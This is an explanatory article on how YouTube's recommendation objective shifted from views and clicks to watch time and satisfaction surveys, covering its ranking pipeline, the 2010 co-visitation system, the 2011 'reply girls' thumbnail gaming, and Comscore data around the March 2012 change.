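# How YouTube changed what its recommendations optimize: clicks, watch time and viewer satisfaction

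## How YouTube chooses videos, and what an objective is

YouTube is a video-sharing site that started in 2005 and has belonged to Google since 2006. Its users upload more than 500 hours of video every minute, according to YouTube's *How YouTube search works*, and the catalogue runs to billions of videos, far too many for anyone to browse. Much of what people watch reaches them through a recommender system, software that predicts which few videos a person would want at a given moment and shows them. Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's vice-president of engineering, wrote in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that recommendations account for more viewing than channel subscriptions or search. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* puts their share at around 70% of all views.

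A recommender needs an objective, a quantity its engineers want it to maximize. In its early years, YouTube used views and clicks. In 2012 it added watch time, and later it began to predict how viewers would rate a video in a satisfaction survey. Since 2019 it has also demoted videos that come close to breaking its rules, even if they score well on these measures.

### Where the recommendations appear

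The home page shows a signed-in viewer a mix of personalized suggestions, videos from subscribed channels and news. According to YouTube's *How YouTube recommendations work*, the system relies mainly on the viewer's watch history to fill the page. Someone who has turned that history off and has little older history sees an almost bare page with a search bar and a menu. The Up Next panel appears beside a playing video, which is the main signal for its suggestions. The Shorts feed plays short vertical videos one at a time, and the viewer swipes to the next one instead of choosing from a list.

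Search works differently because the viewer has typed a request, so the system can score each video against it. YouTube says it ranks search results by relevance, engagement and quality. Engagement has a narrow meaning here, for example how long people who typed the same words watched that video. On the home page the viewer hasn't typed a request, so the system has to infer what they want as well as which videos match it.

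The difference shows up in the statistics YouTube gives video creators. An impression is one showing of a video's title and thumbnail (the still image that represents it) to one viewer. According to YouTube's *Check your YouTube impressions and watch time*, its analytics count only thumbnails that stay on screen for more than a second with at least half their area visible. The click-through rate is the share of impressions that lead to a click. It tends to be higher in search, where people want something specific, than on the home page, where they are browsing. It also falls as a video succeeds. In an example from YouTube's *Decoding CTR & impressions in your Analytics*, a new video gets 10,000 impressions, mostly among fans, at a rate of 9%. A week later it has 100,000 impressions and a rate of 3.5%, but clicks have risen from 900 to 3,500.

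### From billions of videos to one list

When a viewer is watching a video about bicycle brakes, the software has to fill the Up Next panel. A model would take far too long to weigh every detail of every video in the catalogue against everything known about the viewer, so YouTube splits the work into stages. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) name four in *Learned Ranking Function*, a paper on the formula that orders the list.

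Candidate generation cuts the catalogue to a short list. He, Heldt and colleagues (2025), in *PLUM*, describe a recent generator that YouTube now uses. They gave every video a code, a short sequence of symbols that a model computes mostly from the video's content, so that similar videos get similar codes. They then trained a language model from Google's Gemini family to take a viewer's recent history (roughly the last hundred videos) and the video now playing, and generate the codes of videos the viewer would probably click next. The software looks up each code and adds the matching video to a pool. Fewer than 5% of the codes match no video. Other generators add candidates to the same pool, and a pre-ranking step that needs little computation can shrink it before the more computationally demanding models run.

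A model then estimates several behaviours at once for each remaining candidate, such as how likely the viewer is to click and how long they would watch after clicking. For a tutorial on bicycle chains, it might predict a 6% chance of a click and seven minutes of watch time.

To put videos in order, the ranking system combines the several predictions for each video into a single score. The simplest formula is a weighted sum, w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …, where each s is one predicted behaviour and each w sets how much that behaviour counts. YouTube now uses a small model that learns how to combine the predictions into that score.

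Re-ranking then applies rules to the sorted list as a whole, for instance to keep ten near-identical brake tutorials from filling the panel. Demotion, which lowers a video's place without removing it from the site, also happens at some point in this process. Goodrow wrote that clicks, watch time, surveys and the other signals "can be overruled" on grounds of responsibility, but he did not say at which stage.

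All of this happens when a viewer opens YouTube. Todd Beaupré of YouTube said, in remarks reported by Search Engine Journal, that the system starts with that person and looks for videos that suit them. He was answering a question creators often ask, why YouTube is not pushing their video out to people, and said the system does more pulling than pushing.

### Four things that people call the objective

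Ask what this machinery optimizes and there are at least four honest answers.

One is the training label, which is the outcome a model should have predicted in each past example it learns from. Changing the label changes what the model's output means. In *PLUM* the label is the video that somebody clicked, but He and colleagues gave each click a handcrafted score that reflects engagement and satisfaction, and sampled their training examples according to that score. Earlier ranking models at YouTube learned from watch time.

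Another is the ranking formula, which sets the order of videos on the screen. Engineers can reorder every page by changing the formula's weights, without retraining any predictors.

Then there is the metric that decides an A/B test, the experiment in which randomly chosen users get a changed system and engineers compare them with users of the old one. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, keep this metric strictly apart from the label. Write Φ for all the choices that engineers make about a model, including its label, and θ for the numbers that the model learns. Training finds the θ with the smallest error for a given Φ:

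θ*(Φ) = arg min L(θ, Φ)

The engineers then look for the Φ whose trained model does best on a metric M in live use:

Φ* = arg max M(θ*(Φ))

A smaller L does not guarantee a larger M. As the same paper points out, L also can't be used to decide which of two labels is better. Clicks are easier to predict than satisfaction, so a model that learns clicks alone will have a lower error than one that learns both.

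The result also depends on how much of the site the metric covers. One change to a ranking model's architecture raised the metric by 0.12% for that model's own part of the site. The estimated change for YouTube as a whole was −0.02%, with a 95% interval from −0.05% to +0.01%, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

The last objective is the company's goal for the year, or for several years. YouTube once set itself what it called a "big, hairy, audacious goal" of more than a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016. In February 2026 a lawyer asked Goodrow about that goal in a Los Angeles trial over social media addiction. He answered that "YouTube is not designed to maximise time", according to The Straits Times' *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value, not addiction*. The lawyer also showed him company documents in which engagement was a priority. Goodrow's answer is compatible with those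 documents if it describes the ranking formula, since a company can set its goal in hours and rank videos by something else. It is a weaker answer to the charge about the company, because staff who have to meet a goal in hours have a reason to launch changes that add hours, whatever label the models learn from. YouTube has appealed against the jury's verdict, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

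An invented video shows how much the four can differ. The video, "Your Kettle Is Poisoning You", runs for twenty minutes, and its title is a wild exaggeration. It competes with an ordinary video about kitchens for a place on the home page.

| | Kettle video | Ordinary video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks per 100 impressions | 12 | 5 |
| Minutes of viewing per click | 3 | 8 |
| Score A: click probability × minutes | 0.36 | 0.40 |
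| Score B: click probability squared × minutes | 0.043 | 0.020 |

If the label is a click, the kettle video counts as a success, and a candidate generator that learns from clicks will select it for everyone who resembles the people who clicked. Score A still ranks it just behind the ordinary video. An engineer then proposes score B, which moves the kettle video to the top without changing any labels or retraining any models. The engineer runs an A/B test on survey satisfaction, and the change fails because satisfaction drops by 0.2% among users with the new formula. In the same test, total viewing rises by 0.3% because disappointed viewers stay on the site and click around for something better. If the company's goal for the year is measured in hours, it has rejected a change that would have helped meet that goal.

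Real measurements can also move in opposite directions. *PLUM* compared recommendations from its new generator with those from YouTube's older one. The click-through rate for long videos was 1.42 times as high and viewers watched a larger fraction of each video (1.32 times), but minutes per view fell to 0.72 of the old figure, probably because the new generator picks shorter videos. Whether that is an improvement depends on the measure. The live test reported gains for long videos on four measures, which do not include total watch time: engaged users (+0.07%), click-through rate (+0.76%), views (+0.80%) and satisfaction (+0.06%).

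### Why the objective is always a proxy

According to YouTube's *Recommendations*, the official purpose of the system is to help people find "the videos they want to watch and that will give them value". Server logs contain evidence of what people want to watch, but mostly not of what adds value to their lives. Viewers may not know whether an hour on the site was worth it until the next morning or the next month, and they may judge it differently each time.

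So engineers work with a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of one they cannot measure directly. Clicks, minutes watched and likes are proxies for value. So is a five-star survey answer, which comes from the minority who respond and records how they felt when asked. Wang and colleagues describe user satisfaction as a hidden variable that can be inferred only from sparse, noisy signals over days or weeks, so their live metrics are also proxies, though slower and probably better ones than the label.

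A proxy can track value well across ordinary videos but become unreliable once a recommender selects on it. The system searches an enormous catalogue for the highest scores. Some videos score high because people value them, and others for unrelated reasons. A misleading thumbnail attracts clicks, for example, and a longer running time can add minutes of watch time. The harder the system selects for high scores, the more this second group matters, and creators who study their numbers will make more videos of this kind.

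One defence is to use several proxies together. YouTube's leaflet *How YouTube recommends videos* groups the signals about a video's performance under appeal (click-through rate and viewers' feedback), engagement (average view duration) and satisfaction (likes, dislikes and surveys). It puts the reduction of borderline videos under a separate heading, responsibility. A video that gets clicks with a misleading thumbnail then has to do well on the other measures too, though someone still has to decide how much each measure counts.

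### What the evidence can and cannot show

Company posts give YouTube's own reasons for its changes, and the people who write them know the system. Goodrow had spent more than a decade building it. But outsiders have not audited the posts' figures, and the company chooses which ones to publish. For example, Goodrow wrote that YouTube tests its predictions of survey answers against real answers held back from training. This is the right test, but he did not report the results.

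Research papers by Google staff are far more exact about labels and formulas. But each paper covers one part of the system at one date, and the results are nearly always relative, such as a gain of 0.06% on a metric whose level, and often whose definition, is secret. The instructions that Wang and colleagues print for their software agents refer to "Metric#1" and "Metric#2". Readers also can't add up the gains from different papers. *Breaking the Loop* (2026), a study of YouTube Music's home page, reports that when one component changes which videos people see, candidate generators, filters and later ranking steps adapt, and can amplify the intended effect or cancel it.

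Journalists have talked to current and former employees and reported internal arguments and rejected proposals that no official post would mention. But former employees only know what happened up to the day they left, and the people who talk to reporters are not a random sample of the staff. Court cases add internal documents and sworn testimony, though the lawyers on each side present them in the order and with the emphasis they prefer.

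Outside researchers can still observe what YouTube recommends. For *Estimating Attention Flow in Online Video Networks*, Wu, Rizoiu and Xie (2019) used a simulated browser to collect the recommendation lists of 60,740 music videos every day for nine weeks. From these lists and daily view counts, they estimated that links between the videos supplied 31.4% of an average video's views. This figure is not comparable to the 70% for the whole site because it covers only music videos and lists without personalization. They also stated that they were not trying to reverse engineer the recommender. Other audits study the personalized recommendations that real users get, but neither method reveals the objective, because a system that maximizes clicks could produce the same ten suggestions as one that maximizes predicted satisfaction.

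## Views and clicks, 2005 to 2011

YouTube's early home page showed everyone much the same videos, the ones with the most views, whatever their interests. In his 2021 post for YouTube, Goodrow wrote that not many people watched the videos on the popularity page, and that most viewing came from searches or from links on other sites. He gave this as the reason YouTube began to build personal recommendations in 2008. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), he took charge of search and recommendations only in early 2011, so sources from the time are better evidence for the years before that.

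Those sources show that people were already gaming the popularity lists. A place on a list brought a video more views, which kept it there. Tubefilter (2008), a news site about web video, wrote that a series' most-viewed episodes tended to be those with the most lascivious thumbnails. In December 2008, YouTube's *A YouTube for All of Us* announced that software would demote sexually suggestive or profane videos on Most Viewed, Top Favorited and similar pages. In testing, the software had demoted only several of the thousands of videos on these pages each day. TechNewsWorld reported that YouTube also changed how it picked thumbnails so that they would show what was actually in the video. Some producers objected that they needed control of their thumbnails to brand their work.

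Within four years of its start, YouTube was demoting some videos in its lists ranked by views. The demotion didn't apply elsewhere on the site, where a suggestive thumbnail could still attract clicks.

### From shared sessions to a list of recommendations

*The YouTube Video Recommendation System* (Davidson et al., 2010) described the personal recommendations that YouTube then showed on its home page. The paper's main news, according to Greg Linden's blog post *YouTube uses Amazon's recommendation algorithm* (2011), was that YouTube had replaced an older method based on random walks with item-to-item collaborative filtering, which Amazon had developed in 1998. The older method was based on where random paths along the links between videos ended up. Collaborative filtering works from which videos the same people watch, without needing any information about what the videos contain.

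The system starts with co-visitation, the number of times that people watch two videos in the same session, usually counted over 24 hours. A raw count has an obvious flaw, which is that a huge hit turns up in sessions of every kind and so looks related to everything. The engineers therefore divide by popularity. Write c(i, j) for the number of sessions that contain both video i and video j, and c(i) and c(j) for the number that contain each one. The simplest relatedness score in the paper is:

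r(i, j) = c(i, j) / (c(i) × c(j))

Suppose that YouTube has recorded 100,000 sessions, and that 100 of them include a tutorial on bicycle brakes. These invented counts compare three candidates for its list of related videos:

| Candidate | Sessions with the candidate | Sessions with both videos | Score | Compared with chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hit song | 30,000 | 30 | 0.00001 | 1 time |
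| Bicycle chain tutorial | 200 | 20 | 0.001 | 100 times |
| Somebody's holiday film | 2 | 1 | 0.005 | 500 times |

The hit song has the higher raw count, 30 to 20. But it appears in 30% of all sessions, so chance alone would put it in 30 of the 100 brake sessions. The chain tutorial's score is a hundred times higher than the song's. The holiday film scores above both because one person happened to watch it on the same evening. With so few views the score is mostly noise, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that they could not compute a reliable list for many rarely watched videos. A later Google demonstration, *Content-based Related Video Recommendations*, was motivated by the same weakness. Co-watching works well when both videos are fairly popular, but it is little help for a video uploaded an hour ago.

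For each viewer, the system then collects seeds, which are videos the person has watched, liked, rated, favorited or added to a playlist. It pools the lists of related videos for all the seeds. This pool tends to be too narrow, since a person who watched a brake tutorial gets more brake tutorials. So the system goes another step or two outward, adding videos related to the related videos, and removes the seeds. If every list holds 20 videos, ten seeds lead to at most 200 candidates after one step and at most 4,000 more after the second.

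The system then ranks the candidates by a weighted sum of signals. Some signals describe the video itself, such as its view count, ratings, comments, shares and upload date. Others measure how well it fits the viewer, based on how often and how recently that person watched the seed that led to it. Finally, the system removes some candidates to add variety, for instance by limiting how many can come from one seed or one channel. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Cristos Goodrow* episode, Goodrow recalled a similar rule that allowed no more than three videos in a row from the same channel, and he said that it worked.

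The real system was more complex than this. *RecSys 2010* (2010), a blog post by someone who saw the work presented, called the design intentionally simple but noted the paper's warning that its account of the counting was "a simplified description". Davidson and colleagues did not describe any model trained to maximize clicks. Their co-visitation scores are statistics about past sessions and their ranking formula adds up signals, so the place to look for an objective is in the tests.

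### What the engineers measured

Davidson and colleagues compared their recommendations with the popularity lists over three weeks of live use. They measured clicks on YouTube's browse pages, because recommendations had a better position on the home page and would have received extra clicks there. The click-through rate for recommendations was 207% of the rate for Most Viewed, or about twice as high. (Linden's post described this as "207% better", which would mean about three times the rate.) Top Rated and Top Favorited did about as well as Most Viewed or worse. Recommendations accounted for about 60% of all video clicks on the home page.

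This is good evidence that people are more likely to click on videos from a personalized list than from a list of popular videos. It is weaker evidence that they liked the videos, because the published comparison measures only clicks.

But the engineers had other measures. The paper lists five that they used to judge the system:

- click-through rate
- long click-through rate, which counts only clicks that led to watching a substantial part of the video
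- session length
- the time until a viewer's first long watch
- coverage, the share of signed-in users for whom the system could produce recommendations

At least three of these depend on what happened after the click, which conflicts with the usual history of YouTube, in which only clicks mattered until 2012. Goodrow wrote in a 2021 post that "we learned back in 2011" that a click doesn't mean somebody watched the video, but his colleagues were already counting clicks and watches separately by 2010.

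YouTube's own statements do support the usual history. In *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), which announced that year's change, YouTube said that the existing system served videos "based on the number of clicks they receive". A few months later, in a follow-up called *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), it said that search and suggested videos had been "designed to drive views".

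Part of the answer is probably that the system changed between the paper and the announcement. Goodrow told Business Insider that when he took over in early 2011, the team put views above everything else. Engineers applied machine learning to the recommendations to maximize clicks, and views rose sharply. If his account is accurate, clicks were the objective in the strict sense for only about a year, after several years as one measure among others.

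A YouTube employee's forum post from 2011 suggests that recommendations were optimized mainly for clicks but also for watch time. Will Video for Food, a blog by a YouTube creator, reprinted the post, in which a staff member using the name YTPaul answered complaints about lost traffic. He said that at the start of August 2011, YouTube had made its most significant change in some time to the suggestions beside a playing video. The new ranking favored videos with high engagement, which YouTube measured by several factors, "primarily CTR" (click-through rate), but also time spent watching. He called the results overwhelmingly positive, citing an increase in the number of videos users watched and record traffic from suggestions, both of which are counts of views.

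Creators disagreed about what this meant for them. The blog's author concluded that sexy thumbnails were as important as ever. A reader replied that the opposite was true, because videos with misleading thumbnails would now lose their place when viewers abandoned them. Either effect was possible under the policy YTPaul described, depending on how YouTube weighted click-through rate and engagement. Another commenter complained that their Super Bowl video had taken off despite poor engagement, and predicted that fake thumbnails would remain a problem until engagement outweighed click-through rate. In another post, the blog's author reported that he averaged 64% fewer views in October.

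The evidence from these years suggests that YouTube had data on watching and used some of it, but relied most on clicks.

### Why clicks reward deception

Viewers decide whether to click before seeing the video, using information such as its title, thumbnail, channel name and view count. Two videos that look the same on the page will therefore get the same click-through rate, even if only one matches its title and thumbnail. Honest creators are also at a disadvantage because their thumbnails can only show what is in the footage.

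Goodrow's example is a tennis fan looking for highlights from Wimbledon in 2011. The fan clicks on a video that, from its thumbnail and title, looks like match footage, but it shows a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The video suggested in the Up Next panel shows another person talking, and this continues until the fan reaches the footage. The story is best read as an illustration rather than a recorded case, since Goodrow has told it with different sports. In a 2012 interview for the radio program On the Media, he described a boxing match and a thumbnail of a man being knocked out, according to a transcript from WNYC Studios.

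A worse problem with counting views was that viewers who didn't find what they wanted clicked again. A fan who had to try five videos to find a match added five views to YouTube's total instead of one. Business Insider reported that the software counted the extra views as a success.

A little algebra shows how far this can go. Let p be the chance that a clicked video is the one the viewer wanted, and g the chance that the viewer gives up after a disappointment. The expected number of clicks is:

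E = 1 / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − g))

If every suggestion is accurately labeled, p is 1 and the average viewer clicks once. If g is 0.2, one disappointed viewer in five gives up each time. The average then rises to 2.5 clicks when only a quarter of the suggestions are accurately labeled, and to 5 when none are, though in that case nobody ever sees the match. A test that counts views over a week would rank this last system highest. A short test can easily miss the harm, which would appear later, when people stop coming back.

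Co-visitation can make the problem worse. The fan's failed clicks all fall in one session, so the videos of people in bedrooms count as related to one another and to the match. Unless engineers exclude abandoned views from the count, the next fan is more likely to see the same suggestions.

### The reply girls

The most notorious case began in July 2011, when Alejandra Gaitan, a Canadian, started a channel called thereplygirl. She posted short responses to videos that were becoming popular, wearing a low-cut top and showing her cleavage in the thumbnail. Others copied her. Fruzsina Eördögh reported in *YouTube or boob tube?* (Daily Dot, 2012) that each of these "reply girls" made five to fifteen videos a day, and that some had plainly not watched the video they were responding to. Many belonged to YouTube's Partner Program and received a share of the advertising revenue.

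They copied all the tags (the keywords that an uploader attaches) from the popular video, which got the reply into the list of related videos beside it. The thumbnail then attracted clicks. A new video had no co-visitation record, so the software had to use its text to match it with other videos. Once people clicked, the reply and the original would have appeared together in viewers' sessions, so the co-visitation counts could have confirmed the link that began with copied tags. This last step is an inference from the 2010 design, since Eördögh described only the tags and the thumbnails.

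Creators who lost traffic tried to fight back. The Yogscast, a popular group of video-game commentators, replaced the tags on one video with an insult aimed at the women who copied them. The reply girls copied the insult too, and their videos kept appearing. According to the Daily Dot, about 2,100 people signed a petition for tools against video spam, and 600 downloaded a script that hid the replies. Gaitan said she had received death threats during the campaign. Eördögh pointed out that well-known men on YouTube had used misleading thumbnails of scantily clad women before the reply girls appeared.

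Viewers gave these videos unusually large numbers of dislikes, so YouTube had direct evidence of dissatisfaction in its own logs. Gaitan asked in one of her replies to critics, "If you don't like my videos, why do you watch them?" People disliked the videos only after they had clicked, and YouTube ranked videos mainly by clicks, so the videos spread despite the dislikes.

In a later article, *Why YouTube's reply girls are here to stay*, Eördögh reported that other creators put the income of the most successful reply girl, Megan Lee Heart, at $10,000 to $40,000 a month. Gaitan said she had made a similar amount but would not give a figure. These are rivals' guesses, partly confirmed only by Gaitan, but even $10,000 a month would explain why the practice spread.

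The two channels drew a small share of YouTube's traffic. By February 2012, Gaitan's channel had 12 million views and Heart's had 36 million. YouTube was getting about 4 billion views a day in 2012, so the two channels' total over half a year was just over 1% of one day's traffic. The replies were conspicuous because they clustered beside the most popular videos. They show that the method worked but give little indication of how common deception was across the site.

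The story reached public radio in March 2012 with On the Media's *Attack of the Reply Girls!* (2012). When Goodrow appeared on the program a few weeks later, YouTube had just begun to rank by watch time. He said the company had been working on the change since the previous year and that the reply girls were not the only reason for it. The change did not get rid of them permanently. Later that year, Eördögh found Heart back in the related videos, again using copied tags, which could still get videos placed there despite the new objective. Heart's new channel reached 160,000 views in five days.

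### What a click does tell

Clicks also gave YouTube information that it could not easily have obtained otherwise. In a 2021 post, Goodrow called a click "a strong indication" that the viewer will find the video satisfying, reasoning that people don't click on things they don't want to watch. Misleading thumbnails are the exception, but most thumbnails are roughly accurate.

Co-visitation counts also separated videos by language, although no one had programmed the system to recognize languages. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Goodrow described a researcher who was sure that YouTube must fail people who speak two languages. When he asked her for an example, she looked up an academic topic in English, and the suggestions were all in English. She then searched in Turkish for a video about making baklava, and the suggestions were in Turkish. People who watch one Turkish cooking video tend to watch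 others, and the counts reflected this.

An outside study, *The impact of YouTube recommendation system on video views* (2010), used data collected from YouTube's pages and found that related videos were one of the most important sources of views. Search brought more views in total, but the related videos list was the main source for most videos.

An enticing thumbnail can be honest. Goodrow compared it with his bookshelf, where the mathematics textbooks have identical yellow covers and the popular science books have striking covers and provocative titles. He saw nothing wrong with the second kind, because the books are good. Click-through rate can measure how well a thumbnail attracts viewers, but to find out whether the video is good, YouTube needs evidence from people who have started watching it. Goodrow made this point on the radio in 2012 using the example of a camera shop. A salesperson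 can tell you which model most people buy, but would give better advice if customers came back to say how much they liked it. The comparison overstates how much a click reveals, since people think harder before buying a camera than before clicking on a video.

Clicks are also useful for practical reasons. Each impression shows within seconds whether the viewer opened the video or scrolled past it, and both results are informative. A recommender needs to estimate whether people will open a video, because even an excellent documentary has no value to viewers if nobody clicks on it. The 2012 announcement said that YouTube would still consider clicks after watch time became the main signal. In 2025, the generator in *PLUM* was still learning from clicks.

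## The change to watch time, 2011 to 2016

YouTube's move from clicks to watch time began as an argument among its staff in 2011. The fullest account is *Stretch*, a chapter by Goodrow and Susan Wojcicki, who became YouTube's chief executive in 2014, in John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*. The book promotes ambitious numerical goals, so the chapter presents the change as a success, but it also records the objections.

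### The argument inside the company

When Goodrow joined YouTube from Google's product search in February 2011, Jim McFadden, an engineer in Google's research group, was already building a new system to choose the suggestions beside a playing video. The system looked likely to increase views greatly, and Goodrow began to ask whether views were what YouTube wanted. In September he emailed YouTube's leaders under the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". He proposed that, all other things being equal, YouTube should aim to increase the time people spent watching.

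He argued that people have limited attention, so if they spend more of it on YouTube, they must be happier with the videos. More viewing would also bring in more advertising, which would encourage people to make more videos, and those videos would attract more viewers.

Many people at Google disliked the idea. Google had built its search engine to send people to other sites as fast as possible, and this plan aimed to keep them on YouTube. The change would also reduce views, the number that mattered most to creators and users. It would cost money at first too, because YouTube showed ads only before videos, so people who started fewer videos would see fewer ads.

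Goodrow answered with an invented example. Someone searches YouTube for how to tie a bow tie and finds two videos. One teaches the knot quickly and precisely in a minute. The other lasts ten minutes and is full of jokes, and at the end the viewer may or may not be able to tie the tie. His colleagues from Google Search would put the short video first, but Goodrow wanted the long one first because he saw YouTube's job as keeping people engaged. He wrote that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video, or even two minutes of it, than all of a one-minute video.

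Goodrow's argument is weakest where it takes more watch time to mean happier viewers. Someone who has to leave for a wedding in five minutes is not happier with the longer video and its jokes, and a person who watches two minutes out of ten may have given up. Goodrow replied that people who only want to learn the knot will pick the short video. They can if they notice it, but the dispute was about which video to put at the top, where people look first. More minutes plausibly mean happier viewers on average, but if that is true by definition, no result could show that the change had made viewers worse off.

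### From suggestions to search

Goodrow won the argument after six months. YouTube switched its recommendations to watch time on March 15, 2012, a date that also appears in Business Insider and in MediaPost's *As Views Plummet, YouTube Focuses on Engagement* (2012), a summary of an Ad Age report. The change affected the related videos beside the player and the recommended videos on the home page. In a March 12 post on its British creator blog, YouTube said the change would come "next week", which doesn't fit a launch three days later. Another of that year's announcements appeared on the same blog about four weeks late, so the original notice probably came out a few days before the 12th.

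The late one was *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, in which Eric Meyerson, who ran YouTube's marketing communications for creators, explained the policy. It appeared in Britain on September 6, but Candler Blog's *Stats vs. Story* was already quoting it on August 10, and Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* also places it in August. (The Candler Blog's author, unimpressed, advised filmmakers to ignore the numbers and make better videos.)

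Search followed in the autumn. The archive of YouTube's Creator Blog (2012) lists a post on October 11 about a new watch-time report for creators and one on October 12 about the change to search. In the second post, YouTube wrote that experiments with the new ranking had led to "less clicking, more watching", but it gave no figures.

### A longer session

By August, some creators were already trying to exploit the new system by shortening their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them. Others had made theirs longer, assuming that longer videos would collect more watch time. YouTube told both groups that they had misunderstood. It was optimizing for "how a video contributes to a longer viewing session", which included the videos a person watched afterwards.

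The share of a video that people watch, called retention, can point in the opposite direction from the length of the session. So can the number of minutes they spend on that one video. Here are two invented videos:

| | Sleep meditation | Restoring a bicycle, part one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Average share watched | 90% | 60% |
| Minutes spent on this video | 9 | 3 |
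| Minutes spent on later videos in the session | 1 | 12 |
| Minutes in total | 10 | 15 |

The meditation has higher retention than the bicycle video and three times its watch time. But people who finish the meditation go to sleep, while people who like the bicycle video go on to parts two and three. A system that ranks by session watch time therefore ranks the meditation lower because it did exactly what the viewer wanted.

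It's hard to know how much viewing a video adds to a session. Suppose bicycle enthusiasts watch YouTube for 14 minutes on an average evening, whatever they start with. Part one then deserves credit for only one extra minute, even though 12 minutes of viewing followed it. To measure this properly, engineers would have to compare these sessions with those of similar viewers who saw a different suggestion. The August post doesn't explain how YouTube divided the credit.

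The first version may also have been cruder than the August description. According to MediaPost, YouTube had previously tracked only the first 30 seconds of a view, and the new system tracked two to three minutes. If that is right, the software launched in March could distinguish a quick exit from a real viewing, but not a five-minute viewing from a fifty-minute one. YouTube said in August that it had made further adjustments since the launch, which could have included tracking more of each viewing session.

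### What happened to views and watch time

Views across the site fell by about 20% in one day. Goodrow told Business Insider in 2015 that his colleagues were terrified and that he alternated between pride and panic, until the data showed that as many people were visiting as before and that watch time was rising significantly. The August 2012 post also said that watch time across the site had increased "immediately". Neither source gives a figure for the increase.

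News reports from May 2012 did give figures. According to MediaPost's summary, views had fallen by 28% since December, while the minutes people spent on YouTube had grown by 57%, to more than 61 billion in March. These numbers seem to come from Comscore, which measures online audiences in the United States. Its monthly reports can be used to check how much of the shift came after March 15. In the table below, the first three columns of figures cover all of Google's sites, where most video viewing was on YouTube, and the last two are calculated from them.

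| Month | Viewers (millions) | Views (billions) | Minutes per viewer | Total minutes (billions) | Minutes per view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2011 | 157.2 | 21.9 | 471.9 | 74.2 | 3.4 |
| February 2012 | 147.4 | 16.7 | 418.2 | 61.7 | 3.7 |
| March 2012 | 146.1 | 15.7 | 424.6 | 62.0 | 3.9 |
| April 2012 | 157.7 | 17.0 | 434.8 | 68.6 | 4.0 |
| December 2012 | 153.0 | 13.2 | 388.3 | 59.4 | 4.5 |

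The 57% rise is from March 2011 to March 2012. In March 2011, Comscore counted 143.2 million viewers who watched an average of 276 minutes each, or about 39.5 billion minutes in total. According to Comscore (2012), the total had already reached 74 billion minutes in December 2011, three months before the change, and it then fell. The new ranking was live for only about half of March 2012, so it can explain very little of the 57% rise.

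Most of the fall in views also came before the March 15 launch. Comscore's count for February was 24% below December's. Part of this is seasonal, since February is short and people have more free time in December. But YouTube had also been experimenting with watch time before the launch, and Softpedia (2012), a technology news site, described a shift across all of YouTube from the start of the year. The new objective may therefore have had some effect before March 15, but these figures can't show how much.

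The weeks around the launch are more informative. Comscore's figures for views per day were 12% lower in March than in February, about what a 20% fall in mid-March would produce. In April they were almost back at February's level, partly because Comscore counted 7% more viewers. The average viewer watched for 14.4 minutes a day in February and 14.5 in April, so these figures give no sign that American viewers started watching more as soon as the system changed.

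Whether viewing time rose over the whole year depends on which months are compared. VideoNuze's *YouTube's Monthly Time Per Viewer Has Been a Roller Coaster Ride* found that time per viewer rose by 10.9% from September 2011 to September 2012, after peaking at 525 minutes in July. Across all video sites, it rose by 19.8%. But from December to December, the figures in Comscore (2013) give an 18% fall for Google's sites and a 17% fall for all online video. These reports cover viewing at home and at work, and they probably missed much of the growth on phones.

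The clearest change was that the average view got longer. Softpedia put it at 2.96 minutes in March 2011, 3.39 in January 2012 and 3.95 by that spring, and the Comscore figures imply about 4.5 minutes by December. Business Insider later reported an increase from one minute to four, probably a misreading of a rise by one minute to four. The average would rise if people abandoned fewer videos, but it would also rise if the system offered longer ones, so the increase is less clearly a gain for viewers.

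Later figures, which come from the company, are more impressive. YouTube told Business Insider in 2015 that watch time had grown by 50% a year since the change. Jamie Byrne, YouTube's director of content strategy, said in Digiday's *Facebook has a ‘view’ problem, which is good news for YouTube* that watch time in the second quarter of 2015 was 60% higher than a year earlier, and that sessions on phones averaged 40 minutes. He attributed these results to the focus on watch time.

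Some of the growth in watch time would have happened anyway. More people had smartphones and fast connections each year, and YouTube had more videos to offer them. Wojcicki and Goodrow mention that daily views also rose sharply between 2012 and 2016, although YouTube was no longer trying to increase them. Growth in both measures suggests that a good part of the rise came from new viewers and new devices, which would have increased viewing under either objective. YouTube's A/B tests could isolate the effect of the ranking, but its announcements did not include the results.

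Even a perfect test could not by itself have shown that viewers were better off, because time watched was both the target and the measure of success. A rise in watch time shows that the engineers achieved their goal, but it shows a benefit to viewers only if longer viewing means happier viewers. The change rested on that assumption, as did the August post, which stated that if people watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier". To test the assumption, YouTube needed other evidence, such as asking people whether they were glad they had watched. Goodrow's observation that visitor numbers held steady is a small piece of such evidence, since viewers who felt cheated could have stayed away.

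### A billion hours a day

YouTube set its goal of a billion hours of viewing a day in November 2012, at a meeting of its leaders in Los Angeles. Just before going on stage to announce the target, Shishir Mehrotra, who ran the technical side of the company, asked a few colleagues when they could reach it. They thought 2015 was too soon and 2017, a prime number, "sounded weird", so they settled on the end of 2016.

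YouTube set the goal partly to focus its employees. It had about 800 of them when Goodrow joined, and they wrote hundreds of objectives every quarter. A team of ten might list thirty or forty and complete fewer than half. A single round number was easy to remember. Mehrotra made the goal sound less extravagant by pointing out that a billion hours was less than 20% of the time the world spent watching television. According to The Information, a business news site, employees heard that the target would matter more than any other metric, including revenue, and would guide every major decision.

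Goodrow called it a tenfold increase, but YouTube's August post had put viewing at over 4 billion hours a month, or roughly 130 million a day, so the increase was closer to seven or eight times. Watch time had to grow 65% to 78% a year for four years. Growth of 50% a year, the rate YouTube gave in 2015, would have multiplied watch time by only five.

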